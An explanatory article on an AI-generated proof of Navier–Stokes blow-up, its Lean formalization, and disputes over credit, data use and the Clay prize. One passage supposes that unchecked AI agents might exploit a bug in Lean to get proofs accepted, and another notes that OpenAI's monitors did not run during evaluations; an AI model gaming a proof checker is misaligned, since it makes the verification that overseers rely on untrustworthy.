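where χ equals 1 near zero and 0 from 1 onwards, and the numbers b_j grow fast enough to make the sum converge. At σ = 0 every derivative matches the force from before the blow-up. The force is zero from time 2 onwards.

### Ruling out another smooth solution

The last step is to prove the uniqueness that Alternative C relies on. Suppose that v is another smooth flow with bounded energy, the same start and the same force, and let w = v − u be its difference from the constructed flow u. The force is the same for both, so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. Up to any time T before 1, the velocity gradients of u stay below some number M, and the energy of the difference obeys

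d/dt ∫|w|² ≤ 2M ∫|w|².

A quantity that satisfies this inequality can grow by at most a factor of e^(2Mt). Both flows start from rest, so the energy of their difference starts at zero and remains zero.

The other solution, v, can be any smooth solution with bounded energy. Its derivatives and pressure might grow without limit far from the vortex, and energy might flow in from there. OpenAI therefore works inside a ball of radius ρ and recovers the pressure gradient from the equations, without assuming anything about the pressure at large distances. Inside the ball, the energy of the difference between v and the constructed solution is at most a constant divided by ρ. Letting ρ tend to infinity shows that this energy is zero.

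The rival must therefore equal u at every time before 1, so it blows up too.

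## The Lean version and what it checks

OpenAI published its proof as a paper of about 165 pages and as code that Lean can check. Hardly anyone could have worked through the paper in the first days, so anyone who wanted to trust the result early had to rely mostly on the code. A successful Lean check is very strong evidence that the theorem in the code is true, but people still have to check that this theorem is Fefferman's Alternative C, because Lean cannot.

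### How Lean works

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to Lance Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A Lean formalization consists of definitions that give words such as "smooth" exact meanings, statements built from those definitions, and proofs of those statements.

A proof in Lean is an object that a small program, the kernel, can check. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Given this function and a proof of A, the kernel applies the function to the proof and accepts B. Authors rarely write such objects by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that construct proofs, such as one that proves algebraic identities. A faulty tactic can't get a wrong proof accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. For the same reason,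 the check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

Every proof rests on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection, and `Quot.sound` lets one treat equivalent objects as equal. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem. This reveals whether the author has filled a gap with the placeholder `sorry` or added the desired theorem as an axiom.

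Most projects also build on Mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics, which until recently had little on fluid equations. In *Formalizing some fluid PDE theory*, a thread on Lean's Zulip forum, Zheng (2025) asked whether anyone wanted to formalize the basic theory of the Euler equations. Tao replied that this was premature because, as far as he knew, Lean did not yet have even the Sobolev embedding theorem, a standard tool for bounding a function by its derivatives. OpenAI's code used an inequality of this kind nineteen months later.

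### OpenAI's repository

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository contains formal proofs of Alternatives C and D for every positive viscosity. It also contains the agents' earlier result that the Euler equations can blow up with no force. In that theorem, the starting flow is smooth and is zero outside a bounded region. The velocity or its first derivatives become unbounded, and the maximum vorticity grows so fast that its integral over time is infinite.

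The code uses Lean 4.34.0-rc2, a pre-release version. The exact version matters because a proof that works in one version of Lean may fail in another. To rebuild the project, a user runs `lake exe cache get`, which downloads a compiled copy of Mathlib, and then `lake build`, which compiles OpenAI's own files and checks the proofs.

A successful build does not by itself show which theorem the code proves. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) lists the usual checks on a large AI-written proof: it should compile, use only the three standard axioms, and pass a separate program that reruns the kernel. These checks don't show whether the statement is right or whether the AI exploited a bug in Lean. One commenter on Fortnow's post had heard from better-informed people that such bugs seem to matter only in examples built to exploit them, but another thought an unchecked swarm of AI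 agents might well find one.

OpenAI also supplies files for Comparator, a tool that Johan Commelin recommended for AI-generated proofs in a reply to Hatfield (2026) on Zulip. Comparator takes a short file containing only the statement and its definitions, and checks whether the long proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. A mathematician can therefore find out what OpenAI proved by reading the short file, without reading the long proof.

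### Alternative C, clause by clause

C asserts that for some start and some force, no acceptable solution exists. It would be too easy to prove if it required too little of the start and the force, or too much of the solution. The opposite mistakes would only make it harder to prove.

The repository's short description of C mentions smooth data, a smooth force and bounded kinetic energy, but omits the requirement that the initial data and the force fade with distance. The formal statement needs that requirement. Without it, the initial data could be a current of equal strength everywhere. That current has infinite energy, so no solution with bounded energy could start from it, and C would be true without any blow-up.

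Google DeepMind has published a Lean statement of Fefferman's four alternatives, written independently of OpenAI's proof. The table lists the conditions of alternative C, what each one means formally in that statement, and how the flow in OpenAI's paper meets it.

| Condition | Formal meaning | OpenAI's construction |
|---|---|---|
| The start is smooth, incompressible and fades | For every order of derivative and every power K, some constant C keeps the derivative below C/(1 + \|x\|)^K | The fluid starts at rest, so every derivative is zero |
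| The force is smooth and fades | The same, with C/(1 + \|x\| + t)^K and derivatives in time included | The force is zero outside a ball of some radius R and after time 2 |
| A solution obeys the equations | They hold at every point and every time t ≥ 0, with the given start | Any rival must match the exploding flow before time 1 |
| A solution is smooth | Velocity and pressure have derivatives of every order for all t ≥ 0 | The speed is unbounded near time 1, so a rival that matches it cannot be smooth there |
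| A solution has bounded energy | The squared speed has a finite integral at each time, and one constant bounds all these integrals | The proof uses this bound to show that a rival must match |

The condition on the force takes one line to verify. Wherever the force is nonzero, 1 + |x| + t is at most 3 + R. If M is the largest absolute value of a given derivative of the force, then the constant C = M(3 + R)^K satisfies the condition for that derivative, for every K.

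Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets the derivative to zero wherever a function has none. A sufficiently jagged velocity would then count as incompressible, so the statement needs a separate smoothness condition. But requiring the solution to be analytic would be too strong. An analytic function that is zero outside a ball is zero everywhere, so a non-zero starting velocity that vanishes outside a ball would have no analytic solution, and C would again be trivially true.

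Time zero also needs a convention, because there are no earlier states of the fluid from which to compute an ordinary time derivative. Google DeepMind uses a one-sided derivative there. Another project, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, requires the equations to hold only after time zero. The two versions agree for smooth flows, because the equations then also hold at time zero by continuity.

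### Alternative D

In the periodic version, D, the pressure must repeat in each direction along with the velocity. Fefferman's original text did not require this of the pressure, but an erratum added the requirement. Without it, the pressure could fall steadily in one direction and push the whole fluid along, so the initial velocity and the force would no longer determine the flow. D has no separate energy condition.

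OpenAI's paper gets D from C by shrinking the flow by a factor of λ so that it fits inside a unit cube. Shrinking the flow also speeds it up, so the paper starts it later, at time 1 − 1/λ², and it still blows up at time 1. The paper then puts a copy of this flow in each of the other cubes. The copies never touch, so the transport term creates no interaction between them, and the pressure repeats along with the velocity.

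### Errors in formal statements

The history of *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Its contributors closed a loophole in the Navier–Stokes statement in April 2026 and made further corrections in September. One September review found that an error in the P versus NP statement made every problem count as belonging to NP. Kevin Buzzard showed that the statement of the Hodge conjecture was vacuously true because its definition of the geometric objects in question excluded any with points.

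For a time the project also included a single combined target, "A or B or C or D". It can be proved without any fluid dynamics, even though it looks like a fair summary of the prize question. If A is false, some unforced flow breaks down. That flow is also an example for C, and rescaling it gives an example for every viscosity. So either A or C must be true, but proving the combined statement doesn't show which.

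AI checks do not reliably catch such errors. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, recount how members of the Lean community debunked the claim. In its paper, Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Everything in the library had passed Lean's check, but Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations kept the textbooks' meaning.

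OpenAI's case is easier because readers need to examine only a few statements about well-known objects. One commenter on Fortnow's post presumed that somebody had carefully checked the Navier–Stokes statement by then, but did not name anyone. Fefferman, who wrote the prize question, told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved", which is strong support but not a line-by-line audit. Bastounis and colleagues closely examined the code in a fixed snapshot of the repository. They accept that it shows the theorem is correct, and their objections concern the written proof.

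Other AI-assisted work from 2026 has had similarly limited review. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) reports that AI-assisted audits compared its formal statements with the manuscript, and that nobody outside the project had reviewed the Lean code.

### Formalizing the proof in 17 hours

Formalization used to be very slow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, quotes a 2005 estimate of 40 hours for one page of an undergraduate textbook, and supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's paper would take one person 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours. The post calls this a reduction in cost of four orders of magnitude, but it is comparing a person's labour with elapsed time. OpenAI has not said how many copies of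 the model worked on the code at once, and a detailed proof divided into lemmas suits parallel work.

Lean's instant feedback also helps. According to Bastounis and colleagues, an AI model usually drafts a formal proof, runs Lean, and keeps revising the draft until Lean accepts it. The written proof is only a guide, so the model can replace a step that is wrong or hard to formalize.

Researchers were also formalizing much more of the theory of differential equations at the time. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) lists several recent examples, including Scott Armstrong and Julia Kempe's work on elliptic equations, which they believed to be the first formalization of a major theorem in the modern theory. Jacob Bedrossian formalized a theorem about waves in plasmas. Uda's project, *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, covers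 the existence of Leray's weak solutions and uses only the three standard axioms. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished about a week before OpenAI's announcement, stood out for its size. Bastounis and colleagues put it at 13 million lines.

### Where the code and the paper differ

Because the model may change the argument, the formal proof can be right even if the written one is wrong. For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write "this argument" in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

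They found two mismatches of a different kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns an equation that OpenAI solves while correcting the mean flow. The paper claims that controlling m derivatives of the solution requires m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean theorem assumes m + 5. The Lean proof therefore doesn't establish the sharper claim, but a reader can check it by hand. Solving the equation uses one of the four extra derivatives, and the remaining three are enough to make a sum over two-dimensional frequencies converge, since that requires more than two. The blowup theorem doesn't need the sharper claim, because the formal proof works with five extra derivatives.

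The second mismatch lies in the argument that rules out a rival smooth solution, where OpenAI has to show that the pressure at the edge of a ball of radius ρ does little. Let B measure the size of the difference between the two flows inside the ball, and A the size of its gradient. Up to a constant factor, the paper bounds the effect of the pressure by

(1/ρ) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + ρ^(−3/4)B^(3/4)],

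and the Lean code bounds it by

(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/ρ + 1/ρ²) + ρ^(−7/4)B^(3/4).

Neither formula follows directly from the other, but the argument works with either. B is at most about A + 1/ρ, so the largest term in both formulas is of order A^(3/2)/ρ. Friction contributes an A² term with the opposite sign, which absorbs that largest term and leaves a remainder that tends to zero as the ball grows.

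The formulas differ because the paper and the Lean code use different methods. To recover the pressure from the velocity, the paper cites a standard but fairly deep theorem about operators called the Riesz transforms. The Lean code instead combines the simplest case of that theorem, which follows easily from Fourier analysis, with a Sobolev inequality. The model seems to have avoided a result that would have been laborious to formalize. The code also contains a third version of the bound, which the final proof does not seem to use. It may be left over from an earlier attempt.

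Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, because Lean has checked a somewhat different argument. They do not claim that the paper contains an error. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical text, whether it has a faithful translation into Lean. People can still carefully compare this particular paper with its Lean code.

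Formalization can improve a paper when its authors use it to find and correct mistakes. The Lean work for *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* exposed errors and missing conditions, which the authors then corrected in the text. The code still does not cover every estimate in the paper.

### What a correct proof leaves open

People disagree about how much a machine-checked proof is worth before anyone understands it. One of Fortnow's commenters compared such proofs to software that computes integrals, which gives no insight into the answer but is what many users need. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a verdict of true or false can be useful, but argue that mathematicians want a proof of a famous problem largely for methods they can apply elsewhere, and that few will look for those in millions of lines of code. This objection is weaker here than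 for a proof that existed only in Lean, because OpenAI's paper explains the vortex and the pulses in ordinary language. An error in that explanation could still mislead readers without affecting the theorem.

Lean's check also has no bearing on whether the equations describe a real fluid at the scales where the vortex collapses.

Fortnow observed that Lean had taken on a new role in priority disputes, as a kind of time-stamp. Mathematicians can now claim a theorem once the check succeeds and write a readable proof later, as Alpöge and Buckmaster did with the results they released on 7 September. A dated Lean file can show that somebody had a proof by a certain day, but not where the ideas came from. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Olga Holtz said that verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" (quoted in Torres 2026, *No. 025*).

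## The dispute between Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI

Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working for about a year on blow-up with a smooth force when OpenAI heard a rumour about them. Within a week, OpenAI proved a version that meets the terms of the prize problem. Buckmaster called the coincidence a "bright red flag" but did not accuse anyone of taking the work. OpenAI agrees that the rumour started its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw the two mathematicians' work. The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI offered the mathematicians before either result was public.

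### From the rumour to the two releases

The dates of the search come from OpenAI. Information about the contacts comes mostly from a statement Buckmaster released with the papers. The source for Alpöge's message is Bubeck, who dates it only to "that Wednesday", presumably 2 September.

| September 2026 | OpenAI's search | Contacts and announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 | Researchers hear the rumour and launch the agents | |
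| Wednesday 2 | | Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee; a colleague tells Buckmaster about the rumour |
| Thursday 3 | Earliest possible date for the Euler proof | Buckmaster emails an OpenAI mathematician, who replies the same day |
| Friday 4 | | OpenAI asks to talk that day; Buckmaster again suggests the following week |
| Saturday 5 | Agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof | |
| Sunday 6 | Lean check complete | Buckmaster has two calls with OpenAI |
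| Monday 7 | | Alpöge and Buckmaster release their papers just before midnight |
| Tuesday 8 | | OpenAI announces its proof; Bubeck and Altman answer Buckmaster |
| Wednesday 9 | | OpenAI makes a stronger statement about training data |

In his email of 3 September, Buckmaster tried to correct the rumour that Anthropic had solved a major open problem, which he thought probably referred to his work with Alpöge. He wrote that the work was a personal collaboration with no formal agreement, that he paid for his group's AI tools from his own research funds, and that a paper and a formalization would appear shortly. The email, as he quotes it, doesn't name a problem or a method.

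The OpenAI mathematician offered computing power and wrote that any details "would be useful to avoid competing here". In the quoted reply, the mathematician did not mention that OpenAI's agents had already been running for two days.

Buckmaster posted the papers and the statement at 11:58 p.m. New York time on 7 September, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. OpenAI (2026) posted about its own proof on X a little over 13 hours later, at 5:20 p.m. UTC (10:20 a.m. in San Francisco) on 8 September.

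### Buckmaster's account of the calls

Buckmaster spoke twice on the Sunday afternoon with Bubeck and another OpenAI employee. Alpöge did not take part. They told Buckmaster that an internal model had proved blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, and, by his account, made two proposals:

- Alpöge and Buckmaster would post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day.
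- Once the Euler result was out, Buckmaster would be the only author of a paper on the Navier–Stokes proof, which would credit OpenAI's model with finding it.

Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and said everything would be simple if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic. OpenAI's side also said that if it published second, it would say the two mathematicians deserved the Clay prize. Buckmaster declined both proposals.

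He then said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as it had proposed. The reply, he wrote, was "Why would you ruin your career?" When he asked why going public would do that, he was told that if he did not want niceness, "then I don't have to be nice".

Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt. After some time, he wrote, they agreed that it had been in the past few days, after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He also asked whether the model had been trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions where he and Alpöge had put all their drafts. OpenAI's side answered that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he wrote, "I did not get an answer".

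Buckmaster said he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know how the model had found it or whether OpenAI had used the pair's data. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he wrote. Some early coverage went further than he did. Scientific American reported an allegation that OpenAI had used its model to finish the job "with a single prompt", but Buckmaster's statement describes a team that tried several approaches.

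### The replies from Bubeck and OpenAI

Bubeck responded in posts on X on 8 September, which TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports in detail. He says he first wrote to Alpöge to coordinate the two releases. His message offered to share everything, including the human-written prompts, and promised that "all the academic accolades for this historic result" would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI believed at the time, because of the rumour, that the two had also solved Navier–Stokes. Bubeck says he was surprised to learn on the call that their result was for Euler.

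According to Bubeck, the two sides then discussed options, including making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck confirms saying that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He says he "never ever" asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author of his own work. He had also wanted to give the pair access to the internal model so that they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to handle giving it to someone at Anthropic.

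Bubeck describes the end of the call as "a litany of slander", including a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. He says he asked why anyone would risk their career over such accusations and immediately withdrew the remark. He now apologizes for "this extremely poor choice of words". He also says Alpöge refused repeated requests to join the meetings, which made Bubeck feel he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Altman wrote that Bubeck and everyone else on the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout".

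Buckmaster's and Bubeck's accounts of the authorship dispute may describe the same conversation. In his statement, Buckmaster makes the complaint right after describing the proposal for a paper on OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck says that was the only paper he wanted to keep Alpöge off. They still disagree about whether OpenAI was being generous or trying to separate two collaborators. Only three people were on the calls, and TNW could not verify either account. A recording, if one exists, would settle the wording. The corrections that colleagues sent Bubeck over OpenAI's internal chat would show what the company told Buckmaster about the search, and in what order.

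They also disagree about whether Anthropic was involved. Buckmaster calls the work "a purely personal collaboration" in which neither employer was officially involved. Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, and that Alpöge's posts on X made it look at least partly like an Anthropic effort. Both could be right, since an employee can use a company's unreleased model on a private project. A list of the models Alpöge used and who approved their use would clear this up.

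### Whether the rumour steered the search

OpenAI concedes that the rumour prompted the whole effort. It is harder to establish whether news of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work also led OpenAI to work on Navier–Stokes in particular, or on the version with a force.

OpenAI says it began with all the open Millennium problems and moved its agents to Navier–Stokes because of the Euler proof. That proof took about 50 hours, so on OpenAI's dates the move cannot have come before late on Thursday 3 September. Buckmaster's email arrived the same day. It named no problem, but it came from a specialist in fluid equations and mentioned Alpöge, so a reader could have guessed the subject. Alpöge had also heard by then that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. The timing fits OpenAI's explanation, but a tip could also have influenced the choice. The team's messages from that Thursday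 and Friday would show what it knew when it moved the agents, and the tips Alpöge received might show what had leaked.

The force made Buckmaster suspicious because he thought hardly anyone else was working on the version with a force. Scientific American notes that most experts usually write the problem without one. But OpenAI says it gave some groups of agents Alternatives C and D, which allow a force. A company that copied out all four alternatives would have reached the forced version without a hint.

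Buckmaster's suspicion would be more plausible if the groups working on C and D got their prompts after 2 or 3 September. If those prompts went out on 1 September with the rest, the choice of a forced problem needs no special explanation. Buckmaster learned during the calls that work "had started on the unforced problem". This might refer to the Euler question or to the groups on A and B, or it might mean that OpenAI added the forced version later.

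Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. This makes it unlikely that the team devised its own strategy, although it would not have needed expertise to pass on a suggestion to try the forced version.

The dated prompts would resolve most of this, but OpenAI did not publish them with the proof. In August, it had also released AI proofs for ten other problems without the prompts. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had instead published a model's reconstruction of how those proofs came together, based on unpublished reasoning traces.

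A rumour can be useful even if it contains no mathematics, because it suggests that current models can solve a problem. Willison compared the episode to computer security, where hearing that an unpatched flaw exists can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

### Whether the Codex sessions reached the model

The drafts in Codex could have helped OpenAI in two ways. A person or an agent could have opened them during the search, or OpenAI could already have trained the model on them or on data derived from them.

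OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work "through any means" before its release, and says they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. TNW reports that Noam Brown also said nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security clusters without live web access. Brown also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. Records of who or what opened Buckmaster's account data in early September would confirm or refute the denial.

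In its announcement of 8 September, OpenAI said the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have influenced its system through training. But it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from that use (data without the user's name or account details) had helped improve its models. On the evening of 9 September, OpenAI told The New York Times, in a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, "including training".

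The second answer is more definite but covers less. It concerns Buckmaster's prompts, does not mention Alpöge's, and goes back only to about 9 July. That period includes the 15 August breakthrough and everything the pair wrote about Euler afterwards, but excludes most of the year they had spent on the methods of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Both answers would be true if user data always takes more than two months to enter training, but the quoted statement includes no reason for such certainty.

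The data OpenAI could have used also depends on the type of account. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Buckmaster has said who paid for the tools, but not which plan he had or what its data settings were.

If earlier drafts did enter training, their influence could be hard to detect. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training text, which would be fairly clear evidence. But The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* points out that companies can also train on signals derived from conversations, such as which answers users preferred. This might make a model more inclined to try a certain kind of argument without retaining a sentence of the original, and searching the finished proof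 for copied text would miss that influence.

Buckmaster could publish the plans and settings that he and Alpöge used. Only OpenAI can say which user data went into the internal model and the models it was built on, and when it collected that data. An outside auditor could check OpenAI's records for the pair's sessions without making anyone's conversations public.

### How far the methods resemble each other

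On the day of the announcement, Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, according to Scientific American. The magazine added that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. Judging from the papers, however, OpenAI's Euler proof has more in common with their work than its Navier–Stokes proof does.

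| | Alpöge and Buckmaster, Euler | OpenAI, Euler | OpenAI, Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside force | Smooth | None | Smooth |
| What drives the blow-up | A chain of ever finer waves, each amplifying the next | A chain of ever finer waves, each amplifying the next | A single contracting vortex |
| What happens to the errors | The force absorbs them | Corrections remove them completely at each stage | Corrections shrink them until a smooth force can absorb them |
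| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Credited with the strategy | Cited repeatedly | Not cited |

In OpenAI's Euler proof, each stage adds a small patch of waves to an existing flow, and the steep slope of these waves amplifies a finer patch at the next stage. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers work in the same general way. OpenAI acknowledges that the two mathematicians "also use a vorticity layer to amplify a more localized layer", and its paper's historical section cites six papers by one or both of them.

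Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa use a force, so they can leave a small error at each stage and have the force account for it. OpenAI uses no force, so every stage has to be an exact solution of the Euler equations. To get one, OpenAI adds a series of correction terms, with more terms for finer waves, and then proves that one further correction removes the remaining error. All the waves must also be present from the start, and small enough that their sum is smooth. Bubeck's description is fair for these parts of the proof, which are a substantial addition, but not for the underlying idea of a chain of waves.

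The Navier–Stokes proof has no such chain, since its pulses do not amplify one another. But as in the earlier work, OpenAI chooses the flow first and takes the residual as the force, and it corrects the flow repeatedly until that force is smooth, much as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did for the porous-medium equation. Altman's remark that "the approaches appear to be different", quoted by Axios, is therefore well supported for the vortex and the pulses, but less so for the use of a force.

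OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper cites 16 works, none of them by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Its historical section covers work from Leray to Tao's averaged equation and the non-uniqueness results, but doesn't mention that anyone had already produced blow-up with an outside force. The paper does cite Buckmaster's 2017 paper with Vicol, and Lei and Ren later traced the idea behind the pulses partly to that published work.

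Quanta Magazine nevertheless reported that both teams "relied heavily" on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Fefferman told the magazine that the pair were the heroes of the story. Their work could plausibly have influenced the Navier–Stokes proof, since OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes agents the Euler proof to work from. The missing citations matter for credit whether or not the agents used the layers, because someone who read only the Navier–Stokes paper would not learn that the Madrid programme existed.

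None of this is good evidence that OpenAI used private drafts. The Madrid papers were public and the agents could read stored web pages, so some resemblance to those papers would be expected anyway. A step that appeared in both Alpöge and Buckmaster's drafts and OpenAI's proofs, but nowhere in the published literature, would be much stronger evidence. One candidate is the slow rotation relative to gravity that Alpöge and Buckmaster use to cancel a wave's vorticity, but the vortex proof has nothing like it.

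That comparison lacks the most relevant document, Alpöge and Buckmaster's draft on Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, which they did not release on 7 September. Specialists would need to compare that draft with OpenAI's paper. The agents' messages would be even more informative, because they should show when the contracting vortex first came up and what the agents had been reading.

### Andreas Thom's complaint about sofic groups

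Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, made a separate complaint that week about one of the ten August proofs, in which an early version of Astra constructed the first known group that is not sofic. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, as one combines rotations by doing one after the other. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes.

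The proof extends published work by Gábor Kun and Thom on expanders, which are networks where splitting off a large part requires cutting many links. According to the Rényi Institute, where Kun works, Kun had shown how the networks that approximate certain groups break up into separate expanders. Kun and Thom had then derived strong restrictions for cases where the approximating network is a single expander. Astra found a way to match up the separate expanders and extract a single one, which allowed it to apply the Kun–Thom theorem and reach a contradiction.

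Thom and a Dresden colleague had been discussing this "expander matching problem" with ChatGPT for months. Soon after the August announcement, Thom asked Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, whether those conversations had been part of the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. According to The CyberSec Guru, Sellke's whole answer on the point was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

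Thom returned to this answer after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. OpenAI had by then said publicly that it could not rule out an influence from de-identified data, but had given him no such caveat. He concluded that Sellke could only have been answering the question about direct access, and called the reply "plainly dishonest". He also objected that removing a name from a conversation does not remove the mathematical idea in it. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts. Thom has not claimed proof that OpenAI used his chats, but he wants the company to disclose the basis for its denial.

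He has two reasons for suspicion besides the wording. Most researchers expected progress to come from a direction related to quantum games, so he was surprised that Astra took his and Kun's route. He also did not switch off training on his chats until 29 June, about a month before the announcement, and the setting does not cover earlier conversations.

The overlap is striking because the problem he had discussed with ChatGPT was the step that Astra added. But the need for that step was already apparent from the published theorems. Kun's result gives many expanders and the Kun–Thom theorem needs one, so anyone trying to combine them would have to deal with the matching. A search that tried several published approaches could have found that step without private help.

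OpenAI could test Thom's suspicion more directly than Buckmaster's, because the conversations concern one well-defined step. It would have to check whether the version of Astra that produced the proof was trained on any of the conversations from before 29 June, or on data derived from them, and whether it could retrieve them while it worked. If OpenAI found any, it could train one smaller model with them and another without them, then compare how easily each finds the matching argument.

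## The Clay prize and the question of authorship

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide for itself who solved the problem before it pays anyone the $1 million prize, whoever is right about the events of September. It has years to do so. Deciding whose names belong on the proof is harder, because OpenAI says no person devised the argument, and companies and mathematicians already follow conflicting practices.

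### How the institute awards a prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) set four conditions for an award:

- A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since that publication.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
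- The solution satisfactorily answers the questions in the problem's official description, which for Navier–Stokes means Fefferman's text.

To judge acceptance, the institute can look at the articles, books and conferences that discuss a solution and at the awards it has won. If it then finds that the solution deserves detailed study, it convenes a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field, and decides after they report. It gives no reasons for its decision and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years.

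The two-year wait begins when a solution is published in an outlet with named editors and a proper refereeing process. OpenAI's website is not such an outlet, so the wait did not begin when the proof was posted there on 8 September. If a journal published the paper in June 2027, the earliest award would be in June 2029. The institute can relax its requirements for an outlet when experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, and a proof that has passed Lean's check would be a good candidate for this exception. The institute is free to change its rules, and would have to do so to shorten the wait.

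*Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's short summary for would-be solvers, says that the institute accepts no submissions and gives no advice. The institute expects to notice any plausible solution itself, since one would be "effectively unmissable". OpenAI announced that it does not intend to claim the prize, although the prize has no claims process, and that its goal was to report on the progress of its models. OpenAI could keep its paper out of journals or turn the money down, but the institute does not need its consent to study a published proof.

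### What the institute has said since September

On 10 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's public page on the problem, *Navier-Stokes Equation*, still carried the label "Unsolved". That label is consistent with the prize rules, because no proof from 2026 can have completed the two-year wait. Manlio De Domenico made the same point in the title of a post that Torres lists, "AI did not officially solve Navier-Stokes. Yet." In a statement on 11 September, the institute called the problem "apparently" settled, described its process for evaluating solutions and assigning credit as "deliberately unhurried", and promised updates.

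The Clay Mathematics Institute published its promised *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The update refers to "the claims that the Navier-Stokes problem has been settled" but announces no decision. It mentions neither the outside force nor the November proof that doesn't use one. The institute concedes that it wrote the rules when computers and formal verification were much less capable, but maintains that the principles behind the rules still hold. Those principles concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

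The second principle explains why the two-year wait still has a purpose after a Lean check. Lean removes most of the need to wait for errors to surface, but the institute also wants mathematicians to understand the solution, and they learn very little from a successful check about why the theorem is true. On its page about the problem, the institute had given the same reason for asking for a proof: "a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

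### Whether a forced blow-up answers the question

OpenAI bases its case on the official problem statement, in which Fefferman asked for a proof of any one of four alternatives. OpenAI proved Alternatives C and D, which allow a smooth force. The institute's conditions refer only to Fefferman's statement of the problem.

The rules also make it difficult to treat the force as a loophole. For most of the Millennium problems, if a counterexample shows only that the original statement needs a small repair, the Clay Mathematics Institute can pay its discoverer a modest sum from other funds and keep the $1 million for the repaired problem. This provision does not cover Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, where an answer in either direction goes through the standard evaluation. The institute could still decide that a forced blow-up does not answer the question "satisfactorily", and it would not have to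 explain why.

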